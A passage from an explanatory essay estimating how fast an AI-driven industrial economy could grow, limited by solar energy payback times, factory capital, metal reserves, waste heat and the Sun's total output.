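and capacity grows at a continuous rate of 1/T. An economy that depends on this system can't keep growing faster than that unless it needs less and less energy for each unit of output. At a slower growth rate g, expansion takes a share g·T of the energy produced and leaves the rest for everything else.

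| Payback time | Fastest possible annual growth | Share of output needed to double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22 percent | 347 percent (impossible) |
| 1.57 years | 89 percent | 109 percent (impossible) |
| 1 year | 172 percent | 69 percent |
| 3 months | 5,360 percent | 17 percent |

Solar power exceeded this limit for years. A fast-growing energy industry consumes the output of the plants it has already built, as No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) explains, citing a 2009 paper by J. M. Pearce. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 40 studies of the energy needed to make solar panels. Solar capacity grew by 45 percent a year between 1975 and 2015, and in 1992 the energy payback time was about five years. At that growth rate and payback time, building new panels takes almost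 twice as much energy as the existing ones produce.

Around 2008, the photovoltaic industry used 75 percent more energy than it produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Fossil fuels made up the difference. Michael Dale and Sally Benson at Stanford found that output had probably just overtaken consumption, according to Golden's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013). Louwen and colleagues estimate that the industry's cumulative output since 1975 caught up with its cumulative energy use in 2011 in their realistic scenario and in 2017 in their worst case.

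The debt disappeared because payback times fell. Louwen and colleagues found that each doubling of installed capacity cut the energy needed per panel by 12 to 13 percent. An earlier study they mention assumed a fixed payback time and concluded that one type of solar panel could not sustainably grow faster than about 7 percent a year. Treating today's payback times as fixed could be misleading in the same way.

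The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that solar panels take 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south to generate the energy used to make them. The 2026 edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the solar market's growth at about 27 percent a year. At that rate, making new panels uses about a quarter of the energy that existing panels produce. An all-solar economy that doubled every year would have to use 69 percent of its energy to make new panels, with no coal or gas to draw on.

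Published payback times often credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. In an economy without fuel, only the electricity counts, and payback measured that way is usually longer. Part 4 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses this stricter measure, puts the payback time of present utility-scale solar at 1.57 years when every industry runs on electricity. The whole economy could then grow at a continuous rate of at most 0.48 a year, or 62 percent annually. With fossil fuels, the limit is 1.15, or 216 percent. Both limits assume robot labour, round-the-clock staffing, no equipment that only human workers need and no consumption.

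As in Part 1, giving up fuel would keep growth well below 100 percent a year. But even if energy were free, the limit in the fossil-fuel case would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the need for steel, machine tools and other capital goods would then limit growth.

### A power system built to last one year

Binder then asks how short the payback time could become with decades of engineering but no nanotechnology. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for turning ore, air and other raw materials into finished ones, and for most materials this is between a few and a few tens of megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice their minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. More efficient smelting therefore can't shorten payback times much, so most of the savings have to come from using less material.

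Much of the mass in a conventional solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Long-lived equipment is wasteful in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs everything to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The electricity comes from two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Most of the rest is plastic and a moisture barrier. A square metre would take 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night, and so generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

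The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panels do. The table shows Binder's estimates for a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 km, assuming materials are made with today's processes.

| Component | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
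| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The total depends most on how far the power is sent. It would fall to 4.3 days if the power were used where it is generated, and rise to 28 days if the power were sent 3,000 km. Reaching the thermodynamic minimum for every material would reduce the 1,000-km figure to 3.4 days.

Batteries face a more basic limit, because chemical bonds determine both how much energy a kilogram of material can store and roughly how much energy it takes to make that material. A battery therefore tends to take more energy to build than it can hold, unless its main ingredient is nearly free. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, but sealed batteries such as lithium-ion need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Over long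 distances, storage saves energy, because a line that carries only daytime power has to handle the noon peak and needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one carrying the same average power steadily.

### Delays and factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a continuous growth rate of 35 a year, a doubling every week. But builders have to put energy into materials before the finished system produces any, and a panel installed at sunset produces nothing until morning. If every factory is on one site, these delays average 2.4 days and lower the rate to 29 a year.

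The factories that make the system also take energy to build. Normally this hardly matters, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate g, however, the average machine is only 1/g old, so each product has to carry much more of the cost. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy in the metal it has made equals the energy that went into the cell. Binder makes similar estimates for 36 processes and combines them in the equation

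g·T + g²·C = 1

where T is the payback time without factories and C measures the energy tied up in them. For the 1,000-km system with storage, T is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. The table shows the results for all four designs.

| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
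|---|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Factories on different sites would add transport delays, but even with a twelve-day wait at every link in the supply chain, Binder's doubling times stay between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the 1,000-km system with storage would take 32 days to double, not counting delays.

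Several parts of this design have not yet worked outside a laboratory. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes that cheap film could reach about 25 percent and survive a year of sun, wind and rain. Researchers have run the catalyst in his batteries for only hundreds of hours. He relied on the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate the weight and construction time of each factory. Most of these factories need between a sixth and all of the capital that comparable industries use today, but the fleet that delivers the finished parts needs only about a twentieth as much as trucking does today.

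The result doesn't depend closely on any one of these guesses. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise from 10 to about 26 days. By Binder's equation, the system would then double every three to four weeks, or more than ten times a year, not counting delays. The design would have to fail in several ways at once for energy alone to prevent the system from doubling every year.

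### What might be slower than energy

Binder's figure is an upper bound on growth, because a power system that could double in 16 days would grow more slowly if the robots that install it took a year to double. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth substantially, because their energy and capital requirements are fairly easy to estimate. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and he thinks one of these could plausibly be the bottleneck. Binder calculated a minimum replication time for the power system from physical principles, but nobody has done this for a chip industry. His best evidence on complex machinery is still the input-output tables, which give doubling times of months or years.

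Binder concludes that nanomachines would still have most of the same energy requirements. Their batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds and their cables on the same metals, so an economy that stored power and moved it long distances would still take weeks to double. If nanomachines did everything locally, the thickness of the solar collector would limit growth instead, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

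Phoenix's nanofactory would also be much slower if it had to make its own power supply. Generating the 200 kilowatts it needs would take about 5,000 square metres of Binder's film, weighing 500 kg. If the nanofactory produced 4 kg every three hours, it would take about 16 days to make the film alone.

### How many doublings the land and the metals allow

The world now uses about 18 to 20 terawatts (TW) of power, depending on how one counts. Covering all land on Earth with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW). That is 333 times the lower figure, or 8.4 doublings. At 3 percent growth a year, power use would take almost two centuries to reach that level. If it began doubling every year now, it would get there in the mid-2030s, and if it doubled every 16 days, it would take about four and a half months.

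*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a more optimistic estimate, that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use today. That would require capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so panels would have to cover much of the ocean too. But even a limit nine times as high allows only about three more doublings of energy use.

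Some metals would run short before the land did. The table compares Binder's estimates of the material in a system of each size with reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Element | Needed for 1 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
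| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | 1,570 TW | 6.4 |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW | 7.5 |

The shortages of iodine and caesium look avoidable. Seawater contains at least 90 billion tonnes of iodine, though extracting it would cost more than mining it. Only the perovskite layers need caesium, and Binder thinks it should be possible to make perovskite layers without it. Reserves also grow when prices rise, because poorer deposits become worth mining.

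Copper is a bigger problem than Binder suggests. By his own figures, a 1.7 PW system of solar panels would contain all 1,500 million tonnes of the world's known copper resources, including deposits too poor to mine today, yet cover less than a third of the land. He writes that copper would become scarce only when panels covered most of the land. His estimates also leave out the copper in whatever the power would run, such as motors, robots and buildings. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables, though they would have to be thicker. Binder already assumes aluminium for long-distance lines.

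Short-lived panels would also make recycling essential. Once the system stopped growing, it would have to replace itself completely every year.

Lloyd and Forest (2010) were much more pessimistic. In their model, solar power runs into severe material difficulties before 2100 if electricity demand grows by just 2 to 3.2 percent a year. At those rates, demand at the end of the century would be only about 6 to 17 times its 2010 level. Panels have changed a lot since then. Fraunhofer ISE reports that solar cells used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024. The cells in Binder's film contain no silicon, though his power converters do. Estimates of when materials run out depend heavily on the design, and improvements could add a few doublings. But each doubling would still take as much new material as all the previous ones together, minus whatever recycling and thinner designs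 save.

### Waste heat

Even if nuclear fusion removed the limit on land, fuel and waste heat would still limit growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to supply the world's present energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use doubled every year, the deuterium would last 34 years. The Earth would overheat long before it ran out, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

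Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, almost seventy times as much. Sunlight is far larger still: the Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts per square metre. To shed extra heat the planet has to get warmer, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is the waste heat and S the absorbed sunlight, the warming is

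ΔT = T₀·[(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). The table applies this formula to energy from sources other than the Sun, doubling from today's level. The thresholds in the last column are ones that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research.

| Doublings | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Comparable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
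| 0 | 0.02 percent | 0.01°C | |
| 6 | 1.1 percent | 0.8°C | |
| 8 | 4.3 percent | 3.1°C | |
| 9 | 8.6 percent | 6.0°C | Possible collapse of global biodiversity |
| 10 | 17 percent | 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and other mammals |
| 12 | 69 percent | 40°C | Planet begins to lose its water |

Waste heat adds only a little to greenhouse warming for about the first five doublings, but it becomes catastrophic four doublings later. The formula gives the temperature after the climate has adjusted, which the oceans would delay. It probably understates the eventual warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations for western Europe and the continental United States, and the simulations gave 20 to 50 percent more warming.

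Damage would also come earlier in some places than others, because industry is not spread evenly. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on heat from buildings, traffic and factories, emphasizes that the effect of this heat depends on how sensitive the local temperature is to it, as well as on how much is released. An industrial region that produced most of the world's robots could become unbearably hot while the global average temperature was still tolerable.

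The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the day, heat from human energy use would be comparable to heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Growth in energy use then slowed. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, it averaged 2.1 percent a year from 1964 to 2024. At that rate, human heat would reach the same level in about four centuries.

Much of the sunlight that solar panels absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway, but dark panels still add heat by absorbing light that paler ground would have reflected into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore oversimplify when they call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe on the grounds that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam find that even a perfectly efficient panel that reflects nothing would add 30 percent as much heat as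 the same amount of fusion power.

Real panels convert far less of the light, and in some places they do worse than fusion. If a patch of desert that reflects 30 percent of sunlight is covered with panels that reflect 5 percent and deliver 20 percent as electricity, it absorbs 95 of every 100 units of sunlight instead of 70. The panels then add 25 units of heat to the planet to supply 20 units of electricity. On dark ground or open ocean they would add little or none. Builders could offset the heat with reflective surfaces elsewhere, and Balbi and Lingam also mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. But shading the Earth would leave less light for the panels.

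### The Sun's output and the speed of light

Growth beyond this point would have to happen mostly in space. Industry there could collect sunlight that misses the Earth and release its heat without warming the planet. Cooling would still be a large engineering job. A vacuum carries away no heat by contact, so every machine would need big radiators.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long energy use could grow exponentially before reaching successive limits. The table adds their results, converted to doublings, to those above. All doublings are counted from today's level.

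| Limit | Doublings | Years at 3 percent annual growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solar heat reaches 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | 5.9 | 140 | 6 |
| Binder's panels cover all land | 8.4 | 200 | 8 |
| Non-solar heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 9 | 210 | 9 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 310 | 13 |
| Non-solar heat brings the surface to 100°C | 14 | 340 | 14 |
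| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,040 | 44 |
| Expansion would have to exceed the speed of light | 45 to 58 | 1,360 | 45 |

The calculation has the Earth reach the boiling point slightly too late, because it starts from the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect, about 255 kelvin. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin removes one doubling.

The Sun's entire output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but using all of it would add only 31 doublings. Capturing it would take an enormous swarm of collectors around the Sun, so the 44-year figure in the last column depends on construction in space also doubling every year from the start.

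Other stars would hardly help an economy growing this fast. A civilization that spreads in all directions occupies a sphere, and the energy inside it rises with the cube of the radius. If the frontier moves at the speed of light c, energy grows at 3c/R, where R is the radius in light years. Energy can double every year only while R is no more than 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star. After 100 years of expansion at the speed of light, the growth rate could be no higher than 3 percent a year, and after 300 years no higher than 1 percent. At today's growth rates, however, interstellar expansion could add several centuries of growth.

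### Growth in value without more matter

These limits apply to energy and materials, but gross world product measures value. A new medicine can be worth far more than an old one of the same weight. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things with a high value for their weight, such as semiconductors and medical devices. Research, design and coordination may hold back such products, rather than how much material factories can process. Zhu and Zhu go further and suggest that AI could raise total output while energy use falls, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. But they acknowledge that people have usually used such savings to produce more, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

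In continuous rates, the relationship is simple:

growth of output = growth of energy use + growth of output per unit of energy

World energy use has grown about 2 percent a year since the 1960s and economic output between 3 and 4 percent, so output per unit of energy has risen by 1 to 2 percent a year. If energy use stopped growing, output could grow 100 percent a year only if output per unit of energy doubled every year. It would have to be about 1,000 times today's level after ten years and about a million times after twenty.

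Computing is the most favourable case, because its product is information. In what they describe as a rough note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chips perform about 10 trillion operations per joule. They put the limit for ordinary computing, which comes from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 million times higher, and say better software might add a further factor of 10 trillion. Together these improvements would allow about 65 doublings from a fixed supply of energy, but at one doubling a year they would run out before the end of the century. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could raise the limit further.

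If computing grew by a factor of 10 trillion, its economic value might still grow by less, because spending could shift to food, housing and transport, as in the earlier example of a fast-growing sector in a slow-growing economy.

The essay *This Can't Go On* prompted a discussion about how much value matter could support. A page from that discussion, also titled *This can't go on*, reports that nearly everyone asked thought it unrealistic for a single atom to sustain several economies the size of today's. The only exception it names is the economist Bryan Caplan. The discussion acknowledges that such intuitions don't prove a limit exists, and it is especially hard to say how much well-being digital minds could get from a given amount of matter. But the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and output that doubled every year would exceed one of today's world economies per atom in less than 170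 years. Even if each atom could support a million such economies, output would reach that limit only 20 years later.

The argument about value makes no difference to physical production. An economy that makes better goods from the same quantity of metal and energy may grow quickly without adding to its stock of machines, buildings and materials. The physical stock could double every year for perhaps eight or ten years on Earth, and for a few decades more if industry could expand through the solar system at the same rate.
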